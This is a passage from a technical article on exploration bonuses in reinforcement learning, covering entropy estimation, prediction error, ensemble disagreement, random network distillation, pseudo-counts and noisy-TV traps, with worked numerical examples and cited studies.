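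Entropy has the reverse problem, because short records make it too low. Suppose an agent's visits are independent draws from 100 equally likely positions, so that its true entropy is 4.61. In 100 steps it will miss about a third of the positions by chance and visit others several times, and the entropy computed from its log will average about 4.04. With 1,000 steps the average is about 4.55. When there are many more steps than states, the shortfall is roughly

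$$\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

for $K$ states and $n$ independent visits. Real agents need more steps than this suggests, because an agent that moves one cell at a time tends to stay near where it was.

Short records underestimate entropy most for agents that visit many states, so they make the difference between good and bad explorers look smaller than it is. An agent confined to ten positions has a true entropy of 2.30, but its measured entropy after 100 steps would be about 2.26. The gap between the two agents would appear to be 1.78 instead of 2.30.

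### The whole of training or the latest policy

The earlier two-room example showed that a log of all of training can have high entropy even if no single policy does. The computed value therefore depends on which policy, or mixture of policies, the objective refers to.

Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025) point out in *SEMDICE* that agents like APT compute their bonus from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent keeps learning from. The bonus therefore reflects the entropy of the stored data, which can differ from that of the current policy. An analyst who measures only the final policy could conclude that APT failed even if it had filled its buffer with varied states.

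Whether to compute the objective from the trained policy or from the whole training history depends on what the agent is for. If a later task will start from the trained policy, the entropy of that policy matters. If the aim was to collect information, the whole history matters, because the agent keeps its data when its policy changes. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) make this distinction in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, where they analyse policies that maximise an objective exactly, noting that a learning agent's training history may already contain evidence that its selected policy would not gather.

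A researcher who saves the policy at intervals can measure both the entropy of each saved policy and the entropy of the whole training run. The first comes from running each saved policy for a fixed number of steps without further learning, and the second comes from the training log. The researcher should report how often the agent acts at random in the test runs, because a policy that gets its variety from forced random actions may lose it when they stop.

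### Reference agents and seeds

An entropy of 3.2 means little by itself. A random agent shows how much entropy is attained without learning, and an agent trained on a task reward shows how much comes from playing competently. The three entropies are comparable only if they are computed with the same representation and over the same number of steps.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 bonuses using both kinds of reference. It measured how well each agent's learned model of the environment could support a task the agent hadn't trained for, rather than computing attained objectives. On Craftax Classic, a reimplementation of Crafter, the best combination of bonus and model reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Many of the bonuses for entropy or control did no better there than random exploration, although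 they had beaten it when agents controlled simulated bodies and received direct readings of the joints.

In a small environment, one can also compute the highest attainable entropy. It is often lower than the logarithm of the number of states, because an agent may have to cross the same corridor repeatedly to reach the rooms on either side. Adamczyk and Kamoski's algorithm finds a policy with maximum steady-state entropy in deterministic grid worlds without running the agent, and the agent's entropy can then be compared with that policy's.

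Each seed should have its own value of the attained objective. Pooling logs across seeds overstates entropy if each run settled in a different place. Separate values also make it possible to test whether runs with higher entropy explored better, but this test needs many runs. With five seeds, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is about 0.55 with 13 seeds and 0.44 with 20. A five-seed study that finds no significant correlation is therefore very weak evidence that entropy and exploration are unrelated.

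### Direct comparisons of bonuses

Several recent studies measure coverage, the share of possible states that an agent visits at least once. Coverage is easier to compute than entropy. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) proves that visiting a new state always raises the entropy of an agent's visits, while revisiting a state the agent has already visited often enough lowers it. But the paper also notes that maximum coverage doesn't guarantee maximum entropy, because entropy also depends on how often the agent visits each state.

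Yang and colleagues measured both, with 20 seeds per method. Their agents choose a place to reach and then go there, so the study compares rules for choosing goals rather than bonuses given at each step. SUN favours goals that are rarely visited and reachable. AdaGoal and DISCOVER are earlier methods that rely on disagreement among several networks. The table shows averages over training and over the middle half of all runs, and gives entropy as a fraction of its maximum.

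| Method | Coverage | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Random actions | 0.402 | 0.705 |

All three methods attained far more than random actions did. The differences in entropy look smaller than those in coverage partly because entropy is logarithmic. In a world of 2,500 cells, an agent that spreads its time evenly over half of them and never enters the rest still has a normalised entropy of 0.91.

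In the study's grid worlds, every method reached full coverage, and only entropy showed that some agents spent most of their time in a few places. In the pendulum task, SUN's entropy fell during training while the agent was still reaching new states. The pendulum has to swing through the same low positions many times to build momentum, so each visit to a rare state requires many visits to common ones. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't always mean worse exploration.

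*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four bonuses in MiniGrid, a set of small mazes with doors and keys. One bonus shrank with the number of earlier visits to a state, one was ICM's prediction error, and one rewarded randomness in the choice of actions. The fourth, DIAYN, rewarded the agent for developing skills that a classifier could tell apart. The agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames, with five seeds each. The DIAYN agents spent the first 25 million frames on the bonus alone and the remaining 15 million on the task, while the other agents received bonus and task reward together.

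The way an agent perceives its environment can change which bonus works best. When the agents saw the maze as a compact grid of symbols, the count-based bonus gave fast coverage and the most even visits. DIAYN reached the highest coverage in three of the four mazes but generally earned the least task reward. Maps of its visits, from separate runs in fixed mazes, show it lingering in corners and other places that are easy to tell apart. When the agents saw the same mazes as colour images, DIAYN's coverage was poor, and the count-based agent, which now had to count compressed codes of images, failed most of the tasks.

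One of Kayal and colleagues' measures is the number of distinct observations an agent has seen, divided by the highest count that any of the bonuses achieved. Adding a bonus that achieved a higher count would lower every other agent's score, even though those agents had done nothing differently. The paper's second measure, the share of positions visited, doesn't have this problem.

In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested seven bonuses with five seeds on the same learning program, DreamerV2, so that only the bonus differed. They measured coverage on six continuous-control tasks, and only their own bonus, CIG, stayed competitive on all six. On MiniGrid they counted completed tasks, and APT completed about twice as many as CIG in one maze. APT's low entropy in Crafter therefore doesn't mean that it explores badly everywhere.

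Joseph and colleagues didn't include a random agent among their six rival methods, so their comparison ranks the bonuses but doesn't show whether the weakest did better than random actions. Kayal and colleagues used PPO without a bonus as their baseline, which shows what a bonus adds to ordinary training but not how much coverage random actions would give.

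## Does the bonus measure the objective?

Comparisons like these rank bonuses by the behaviour they produce. Whether a bonus measures its objective is a separate question, which can be answered largely from its formula.

The same policy can maximise both the bonus and the objective even when the two differ, for example when the bonus is always three times the information gain. But ranking single steps correctly isn't enough, because an agent maximises a sum over many steps. Suppose one route has a single step worth 9 units of information, and another has three steps worth 4 units each. The longer route is better, with 12 units against 9. A bonus equal to the square of the information would rank every step correctly, but it would total 81 on the shorter route and 48 on the longer one, so the agent would choose the shorter route.

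### Prediction error and its four sources

ICM, which did well in Atari, rewards prediction error. One network turns each image into a list of features. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The bonus is the forward model's squared error,

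$$b = \|\hat\phi(s') - \phi(s')\|^2,$$

where $\phi(s')$ stands for the features of the next image and $\hat\phi(s')$ for the prediction. As *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the inverse model makes the features retain information related to the agent's actions and ignore the rest. A cloud that drifts past whatever the agent does is no help in guessing the action, so the features can leave it out.

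The bonus stands for information gain on the assumption that a large error means there is a lot to learn. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four sources of prediction error:

- *Too little data.* The model has seen few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty.
- *Randomness.* The outcome varies even when the situation and the action are the same.
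- *A model that is too limited.* The model lacks some necessary information, or can't represent the true relationship.
- *Failed optimisation.* The model could represent the relationship, but training doesn't find the right weights.

High prediction error is a good reason to explore only when it comes from a lack of data. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) describes a robot arm that handles a bunch of keys. The movement of the keys isn't inherently random, but where each key ends up is so hard to predict that the error stays high. The robot could go on playing with the keys and never try another object.

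ICM's error can also be too small. Suppose a lamp shows whether a distant door is unlocked. The lamp rarely changes at the moment the agent acts, so it helps little in inferring which action the agent took, and the features may omit it. If they do, the agent gets no bonus for finding out what makes the lamp change.

### Disagreement between models

A simple example shows how far prediction error can be from information gain. Suppose the next state is a single number, equal to an unknown mean plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The agent's belief about the mean is also Gaussian, and its variance $v$ is the *model variance*. The expected information gain from one visit is

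$$\mathrm{IG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{v}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

It depends on how large the model variance is relative to the noise. The table compares a noisy place, with a model variance of 1 and a noise variance of 100, to a quiet place, with a model variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.01.

| Quantity | Noisy place | Quiet place |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared prediction error | 101 | 0.11 |
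| Entropy of the prediction | 3.73 | 0.32 |
| Model variance | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected information gain, in nats | 0.005 | 1.20 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would value the noisy place about 900 times as highly as the quiet one, although one visit to the noisy place would teach it almost nothing.

Pathak and colleagues proposed ensemble disagreement as an alternative. They trained five forward models, each with different initial weights and a different random resample of the data, and used the variance among their predictions as the bonus:

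$$b = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|f_i(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\big\|^2.$$

Here $f_i$ is the prediction of model $i$, $\bar f$ is the average prediction and $k$ is the number of models. Where the agent has plenty of data, the models agree even about random outcomes, because they all converge on the average outcome. The formula doesn't include the actual next state, so an agent can also compute this bonus for actions it hasn't taken.

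In the Gaussian example, an ideal ensemble's disagreement is the model variance alone, so it prefers the noisy place ten to one. This preference does fade as data accumulate, but that can take a long time. After $n$ visits, the model variance is

$$v_n = \frac{v\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n v}.$$

An agent that always went where disagreement was highest would visit the noisy place 900 times before its model variance there fell to 0.1. Those visits would yield 1.15 nats of information in total, slightly less than a single visit to the quiet place would.

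*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that uses disagreement to approximate expected information gain. In the Gaussian case, the approximation is good if the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the same everywhere and the model variance $v$ is small in comparison. Information gain is then close to $v/2\sigma^2$, a fixed multiple of disagreement.

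The logarithm matters when the model variance is large. Suppose the noise variance is 1 everywhere. One visit to a place with a model variance of 10 yields 1.20 nats of information, while visits to ten separate places with a model variance of 0.5 yield 2.03 nats in total. The disagreement bonus is 10 for the single visit but totals only 5 for the other ten.

In practice, an ensemble also has to approximate the agent's belief. Models with the same architecture can make the same mistake and so agree, which is why Pathak and colleagues varied the initial weights and the data. The variance of only five predictions is also a rough estimate. For one Gaussian feature and independent models, its standard error is about 71% of the true variance, although averaging over many features reduces this. More models would improve the estimate but take more memory and computation. In *Variational Dynamic for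 Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, about ten times as many as ICM's forward model.

Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors rather than of their predictions. This did significantly worse in Atari games. If the truth is 5 and two models predict 4 and 6, the models disagree, but their errors are equally large and so have no variance. Rewarding disagreement matched or slightly beat rewarding prediction error in most of the games. Performance was measured by game score, which the agents never saw, so these results are evidence about exploration, not about how much information the agents gained.

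### Estimating information gain with an ensemble

An ensemble can take noise into account if each of its models predicts a whole distribution instead of a single value. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate expected information gain as

$$H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(s')\Big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p_m(s')\big],$$

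where $p_m$ is the distribution that model $m$ predicts and $M$ is the number of models. This is the earlier formula for information gain as a difference between two entropies, with an ensemble in place of the belief. In the noisy place every model would predict a variance of about 100. Averaging their predictions would barely increase the entropy, so the estimate would be close to zero.

With $M$ models, the estimate of information gain can't exceed $\ln M$, which it reaches when the models' predictions don't overlap. For five models the limit is 1.61 nats, so the estimate can't distinguish a place where the agent would gain 2 nats from one where it would gain 5.

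Caron and colleagues tested their estimate in two noisy versions of MountainCar, one with constant noise and one with noise that was stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. The agent planned with its ensemble and had 1,000 steps to escape from the valley. Its bonus was either expected information gain or the entropy of the prediction. The table shows how many of 20 runs reached the goal.

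| Bonus | Constant noise | Noise that depends on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 | 18 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 10 | 8 |

A random agent never escaped, even in 10,000 steps. The planning method was the same for both bonuses, so this is good evidence that a better estimator can improve exploration. But the researchers measured coverage and success, and didn't calculate how much information each agent gained over its run.

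The gap under constant noise is harder to explain, because the entropy of the prediction should then equal information gain plus a constant. Caron and colleagues point out that approximation errors can distort the estimates. The constant itself may also contribute to the gap. If an episode ends when the car escapes, adding the same amount to the reward at every step changes how much the agent gains or loses by staying in the valley.

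Planning mattered as well as the quality of the estimate. With constant noise, an ordinary PPO agent that received the information-gain bonus scored −1,000, the same as the random agent. In a chain of 50 states, Caron and colleagues replaced the ensemble with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a proper probability distribution over the function being estimated, and the results were only marginally better. At least in that small environment, the ensemble was a good enough substitute for such a distribution, and planning seems to have made a much larger difference.

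### VIME's approximate belief

VIME, by Houthooft and colleagues, measures how far each transition moves the agent's belief about the dynamics. It represents that belief as an independent Gaussian for each weight in a neural network. Data often determine a combination of weights, such as the sum of two, but leave each weight uncertain, and independent Gaussians can't represent this. VIME also takes only one optimisation step towards the new belief after each transition, rather than fitting it fully, and calculates the distance from that step.

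The form of the belief affects exploration in practice. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's independent Gaussians with a belief that allows correlations between weights, and kept the policy-learning method the same. The new agents explored considerably more efficiently on all three tasks, judging by task reward. The paper attributes the improvement to a better model of uncertainty, which is plausible because nothing else was meant to change.

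A better belief doesn't remove the effect of rescaling. Houthooft and colleagues divide the distance by an average of the medians from recent trajectories. Suppose three early training steps yield 0.5, 1 and 1.5 nats and the divisor is 1. If three later steps yield a thousandth as much, and the divisor has fallen in proportion, they earn the same bonuses. The bonus then shows which steps are more informative than others, but not whether any is still worth taking. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the rescaled bonus has the same effect as the unscaled one because the variance of the distances goes to zero once the model has learned everything. That argument may fail if the divisor shrinks as fast as the distances.

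VIME's bonus also depends on what actually happens, whereas expected information gain depends on what the agent believes will happen. In the lever example, the expected information gain of the first pull is 0.248. The average bonus for that pull, before rescaling, is 0.179 if the lever is the 10% version and 0.523 if it is the 90% version, which the agent thought unlikely. An agent with mistaken beliefs can therefore receive a larger bonus than it expected.

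### When every action is equally informative

Even an exact calculation of information gain can't guide an agent if the result is the same for every action. Corva (2026) discusses such a case in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions partly for the information they expect to gain. In this case, the agent tracks a hidden state using noisy observations. The state changes linearly, each action adds a known amount to it, and all the noise is Gaussian with fixed variance.

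In this model, an action shifts the agent's estimate of the hidden state but doesn't affect how uncertain the estimate is. Information gain depends only on the variances, so it is the same for every action. Corva credits the general proof to Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries. Their result also covers plans of any length, so planning further ahead doesn't change this.

Corva's own contribution is to show that the information term can vary again if the noise depends on the state. In one example, the agent's predicted variance for the hidden state is 2 and the noise variance is 1 everywhere, so staying at position 0 and moving to position 2 both yield $\frac{1}{2}\ln 3 \approx 0.55$ nats. If the noise variance is instead $1 + x^2$ at position $x$, it rises to 5 at position 2. Moving there then yields only $\frac{1}{2}\ln 1.4 \approx 0.17$ nats, which gives the agent a reason to stay at position 0,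 where its sensor is less noisy.

In Corva's model, the agent already knows the dynamics and gains information about the hidden state. When an agent is still learning the dynamics, some actions can yield more information than others, even in a linear system. Suppose the next state equals an unknown number $\theta$ times the action, plus noise with a variance of 1, and the agent's belief about $\theta$ also has a variance of 1. An action of 0 yields no information, an action of 1 yields 0.35 nats and an action of 3 yields 1.15. The constant result is therefore not an argument against information gain in linear models generally. But it shows that a correct estimator can produce a flat bonus, in which case a more accurate estimator would not make the bonus vary.

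### Random network distillation and NovelD

RND's prediction task has a definite answer, the output of a fixed random network called the *target network*. A *predictor network* learns to imitate it, and the bonus is the squared error:

$$b = \|\hat f(s') - f(s')\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the target network and $\hat f$ the predictor. The target network always gives the same output for the same observation, which rules out randomness as a source of error. Its designers can also make sure that the predictor is able to represent it, so the model isn't too limited. The remaining sources are too little data and failed optimisation.

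Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of a second digit, then measured its error on new images of the second digit. The error fell as the number of examples of that digit rose, as it should for a measure of novelty. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on the RND bonus alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

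RND's prediction task doesn't require the agent to learn how the environment works. An agent that has often seen a certain door both open and shut will get little bonus for seeing it again, even if it doesn't know what makes the door open. RND's bonus is therefore a good proxy for information gain only if unfamiliar observations tend to occur where the agent has a lot to learn about the dynamics.

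Burda and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the prediction error in random network distillation (RND) might estimate the variance of an ensemble. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for infinitely wide networks that have finished training. If the target and predictor have $K$ outputs, half of the average squared error has the same distribution as the variance among $K+1$ separately trained networks, so one RND model with many outputs can replace many networks.

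In this limit, the variance depends on which inputs are in the training data but not on the targets the networks were trained to predict. The equivalence therefore supports RND as a measure of where the agent has been, but not of what remains to be learned about the dynamics, because the ensemble would have the same variance whether those dynamics were simple or complicated.

Zanger and colleagues also show that RND's prediction error can match the uncertainty of an exact Bayesian belief, but only if the designer replaces the usual target with one built from the predictor's initial gradients. In a numerical test with ten training points, the gap between RND and an ensemble shrank as the networks became wider, even at practical widths. It is still an open question how RND behaves at finite width, where networks learn new features during training. The theorem also assumes that training has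 finished on fixed data, whereas an agent's predictor trains on a changing stream of observations.

RND's error doesn't translate directly into a number of visits either. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which the target's output is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. An ideal predictor would output the average of the draws it has seen, and after $n$ visits its expected squared distance from the true mean would be $\sigma^2/n$. A real predictor's bonus has one part that reflects this count and another that reflects how far the predictor is from the ideal one. The paper bounds the bonus by the sum of the two, although this step generally requires an extra factor of 2. If $\sigma^2$ is zero, the method becomes ordinary RND and the count part disappears, so the bonus depends entirely on how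 well the predictor has trained.

The bonus also depends on the scale of the observations. The target network never adapts, so if its inputs are on the wrong scale, its outputs may hardly vary and the bonus then carries little information. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract the running mean from each input, divide by its running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. This can magnify rare changes, whether or not they matter for exploration. A pixel that has been lit in one of every 10,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so lighting it gives a value near 100, which clipping reduces to 5.

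NovelD, one of the agents in the Crafter study, takes RND's error as a measure of novelty and rewards an increase in it:

$$b = \max\big(\mathrm{nov}(s') - \alpha\,\mathrm{nov}(s),\, 0\big),$$

where $\mathrm{nov}$ is the RND error and $\alpha$ a weight, usually 0.5. The agent earns this only on its first visit to a state in each episode. Suppose novelty is 1 in familiar territory and 10 in unfamiliar territory. Crossing into the unfamiliar part earns 9.5, and each new state inside it earns 5. RND would give 10 in both cases.

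Subtracting the novelty of the current state makes the bonus a worse measure of information gain, because a state's information value doesn't depend on how familiar the previous state was. If the dynamics are equally unknown throughout the unfamiliar territory, a step inside it is as informative as the step across its boundary.

### Pseudo-counts and the bound on information gain

Pseudo-counts have a proven relation to information gain, though it is weaker than later accounts sometimes suggest. They extend the idea of counting visits to situations that almost never repeat exactly, such as camera images. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a *density model*, which assigns a probability to each image on the basis of the images seen so far. If the model gives an image the probability $\rho$, and would give it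 $\rho'$ after seeing it once more, the pseudo-count is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, then $\hat N = 1.94$, as if the agent had seen the image about twice among 97 images. For a familiar image, one more sighting changes the probability less, so the pseudo-count is higher. The bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, with a small constant added to $\hat N$ to keep the bonus finite.

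Bellemare and colleagues use the *prediction gain*, $\mathrm{PG} = \ln\rho' - \ln\rho$, to connect this bonus with information gain. For a density model that averages over many candidate models, each of which raises the probability of an image after seeing it, they prove that

$$\mathrm{IG} \le \mathrm{PG} \le \frac{1}{\hat N} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{PG} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N}}.$$

In the example, prediction gain is 0.41, $1/\hat N$ is 0.52 and $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is 0.72. Information gain is at most 0.41 but could be close to zero, so a large bonus doesn't guarantee a large information gain. Caron and colleagues write that Bellemare and colleagues showed that counts and pseudo-counts can be interpreted as information gain, but the theorem shows only that the bonus is an upper bound on information gain.

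A density model describes which images occur, not what the agent's actions do. Suppose a button sends the agent to one of two familiar rooms with unknown odds. Pressing it would teach the agent about the dynamics, but the bonus would be small because neither room is new. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its bound applies to learning about the density model, not about the dynamics.

For familiar states, $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ can be far larger than the bound $1/\hat N$. At a pseudo-count of 10,000, it is a hundred times as large. Bellemare and colleagues consider this an advantage, citing Kolter and Ng's proof about agents whose bonus is never more than a fixed multiple of $1/N$, where $N$ is the real count. Such an agent can't have a general guarantee of near-optimal performance on a task, because it may explore too little. A designer who cares about the task may therefore have good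 reason to choose a bonus that overstates information gain.

Pseudo-counts can also drift away from real counts. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the two grow roughly in proportion under certain assumptions, including one about how fast the density model learns. Bellemare and colleagues give the example of a model that, after its $n$th observation, moves all its probabilities a fraction $n^{-2/3}$ of the way towards that observation. It converges on the right probabilities, but its pseudo-counts fall further behind the real counts over time. For an image that makes up 10% of a million observations, the real count is 100,000 and the pseudo-count only about 1,000, which makes the bonus ten times too large. If the fraction were fixed at 0.001, the pseudo-count would level off near 100.

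A model can therefore represent the distribution of images well and still give poor counts. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* lists the practical requirements as a powerful density model, strict updating after each observation, and a probability that always rises when the agent sees an image again.

Even rough pseudo-counts can be useful. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, Bellemare and colleagues compared pseudo-counts for the chicken's starting position and the far side of the road. By the end, the real counts were about 140,000 and 1,285. The pseudo-counts were much smaller and had a different ratio, but the starting position still had the higher one, and the pseudo-count for the far side was almost zero when the chicken first arrived. With a bonus based on pseudo-counts, an agent learned to get through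 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames.

### Nearest neighbours and the scale of the features

APT's bonus stands for state entropy and uses a particle entropy estimator. A network turns each state into a list of features $z$, and the agent looks for the $k$ most similar states in a sample of its stored experience. A common form of the bonus is

$$b = \ln\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|z - z_j\|\Big),$$

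where $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are the nearest neighbours. States in a rarely visited region have distant neighbours. If there are $d$ features, the density of visits near $z$ is roughly proportional to one over the distance to the power $d$. The logarithm of the distance is thus a measure of how rare the state is, and entropy is the average of such a measure over all visits.

The bonus depends on distance, so it also depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose one feature is the agent's position in cells, another is the number of items it carries, and all the stored neighbours are at position 0 and carry nothing. The table shows the bonus for walking three cells and for picking up one item without moving.

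| Features | Three cells away, no item | Same position, one item |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Number of items multiplied by 10 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | ln 11 ≈ 2.40 |
| Both features divided by 100 | ln 1.03 ≈ 0.030 | ln 1.01 ≈ 0.010 |

On the original scale, walking earns twice as much as picking up an item. After the change to the item feature, picking up an item earns more than walking. The environment and the states are the same in both cases, and a count of distinct states would give the two new states equal weight. Even dividing both features by the same number changes the ratio of the bonuses, because of the 1 inside the logarithm.

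Exact entropy is less sensitive to scale than the estimate is. If the features are continuous, multiplying one of them by 10 adds $\ln 10$ to the entropy of every policy's visits, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The estimate is more sensitive because limited data can leave nearest neighbours far apart. With enough data they would be close, and scale would matter less, apart from the effect of the added 1.

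If a network stretches some regions of the state space and compresses others, more data won't correct the distortion. Even the exact entropy of the features can rank policies differently from the entropy of the original states. An agent could then earn a large bonus by moving around in a stretched region that contains few states the researcher cares about.

The number of features also matters. If states vary independently in 100 features, each with a variance of 1, two states are typically about 14 units apart, give or take 1. A neighbour at distance 14 gives a bonus of 2.71 and one at distance 15 gives 2.77, so the bonus barely distinguishes an ordinary state from an unusual one.

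In Crafter, the landscape around the player may account for most of the distance between two states. A newly crafted tool would then barely change APT's bonus, which could explain the low entropy APT reached in this game.

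## Does randomness in the environment attract the agent?

Suppose a maze contains a television, and the agent has an action that switches it to a random channel. An agent that earns prediction error as its bonus can get stuck there in four steps:

1. The agent changes the channel. Its model can't predict the new picture, so the agent earns a large bonus.
2. The learning algorithm makes the actions that led to this bonus more likely.
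3. The model trains on the picture. This doesn't help it predict the next one, so the bonus at the television stays large.
4. The model gets better at predicting the rest of the maze, so the bonus there shrinks and the television becomes more attractive by comparison.

An agent attracted to randomness is missing its objective if it was built to seek information gain, and the fault lies in its exploration bonus. If it was built to maximise state entropy, it may be doing exactly what its designer asked for.

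### A coin and a screen

Suppose an agent flips a fair coin and starts with a uniform belief about how often it lands heads. The first flip has an expected information gain of 0.19 nats. After 100 flips, half of them heads, one more flip has an expected gain of only about 0.005 nats. The expected surprise is 0.69 nats both times, because a fair coin is unpredictable. Over the 100 flips, surprise adds up to 71.4 nats, but the agent's belief moves by only 1.6 nats. An agent that maximised information gain exactly would soon stop flipping the coin. If an agent with that objective keeps flipping, its bonus is a poor approximation of information gain.

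Even an exact agent stays longer when there is more to learn. Suppose a screen shows one of 1,000 equally likely pictures at each step, but the agent doesn't know this and starts with a flat belief about their frequencies. It gains 0.42 nats from its first look. After 1,000 looks, it still gains 0.22 from one more, which is more than it gains from the first flip of the coin. The gain falls to 0.005 only after about 100,000 looks. A long stay at a noisy TV therefore doesn't prove that the bonus is wrong, though staying after there is almost nothing left to learn is stronger evidence that it is.

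Maximising state entropy, by contrast, draws the agent to the screen. Suppose the agent can move freely between ten positions, one of which faces the screen, and its state includes the picture. There are then nine states away from the screen and 1,000 at it, one for each picture. Entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time in all 1,009 states, which means spending 99.1% of its time at the screen.

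| Behaviour | Entropy with pictures counted | Entropy of positions only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time at all ten positions | 2.99 | 2.30 |
| 99.1% of the time at the screen | 6.92 | 0.07 |

A better entropy estimator would only make this agent find the screen more reliably. Even a screen with nine pictures would take up half the agent's time. To prevent this, the designer has to leave the pictures out of the state or choose a different objective. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, warn that maximising state entropy can lead to degenerate behaviour such as watching a noisy TV.

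### The television in the maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) hadn't seen agents get stuck on noise in video games, so in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* they put a television into a simulated maze to demonstrate the effect. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. With this reward alone, PPO agents never found the goal. When they also received a prediction-error bonus, they typically learned to reach it every time.

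The researchers then added the television and an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The task reward may have helped by giving agents that happened to reach the goal a reason to leave the television, which agents that earn only the bonus don't have. The experiment measured task reward, so it shows that the television delayed success, but not how long the agents watched it or how much information they gained.

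The television slowed learning with both kinds of features tested, those from a fixed random network and those from an inverse model, as in ICM. The result for the inverse model may be surprising, because ICM's features can leave out a television that changes channels by itself, just as they can leave out a drifting cloud.

When the agent holds the remote control, a new picture is the clearest sign that it has just pressed the button, so the inverse model has to detect whether the picture changed. Because the network computes the features of each image separately, it can only detect a change if the features contain something about each picture. The forward model then has to predict those features, which it can't do because the channel is random.

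### Traps without true randomness

Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too limited, or partial observation can cause the same problem in an environment with no randomness. A screen that shows the digits of pi one after another is deterministic, but a small network won't learn to predict it. A lamp that lights up on every tenth step is easy to predict for an agent that can count steps, but seems random to one that sees only the current image.

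Memory would solve the problem with the lamp but not with a random channel, so these cases need different fixes. A method that filters out whatever its model can't predict might permanently hide the lamp from the agent, even though there was something to learn.

In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found a trap in the unmodified Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite. Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. An agent with an ICM-style bonus repeatedly left and re-entered the maze while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

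This agent's game score rose because banks sometimes reappeared right on top of the car, but the agent covered much less of the maze. Anyone who judged exploration by the score would have wrongly concluded that the agent was exploring well.

### Random network distillation

RND's target network is fixed, so a television with 20 pictures would stop producing a bonus once the predictor had learned all 20. But a picture that is new to the predictor still produces a bonus, even if it is pure noise.

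*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) shows how much this depends on what RND receives as input. The experiment uses a 30 by 30 grid in which each cell shows the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell keeps the same picture throughout. In the right half, the pixels are random on every visit, which gives about $10^{60}$ possible pictures. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary, and its world model has to learn which picture each cell shows.

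When RND received the picture, the agent's share of time in the learnable half fell from 22.3% early in training to 1.3% in the last 5,000 of 35,000 steps. When RND received the agent's position instead, the share in those last steps was 52.8%. Positions become familiar, so RND then works much like a count of visits. This keeps randomness from attracting the agent, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer cells where it can learn something.

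Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They added an action that replaced the next frame with greyscale photographs, and trained agents on the bonus alone. In the normal games, RND and inverse-model features did better than bonuses based on raw pixels, but both were vulnerable to the photographs. The researchers suggest that RND can escape a trap with few new states but not one with many.

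### Subtracting the predicted noise

An aleatoric mapping agent, which is Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own proposal, estimates how noisy each outcome is and deducts that from its bonus. Its network has two outputs, a prediction $\hat s'$ of the next state and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ that says how far off the prediction is likely to be. For a single feature, training minimises

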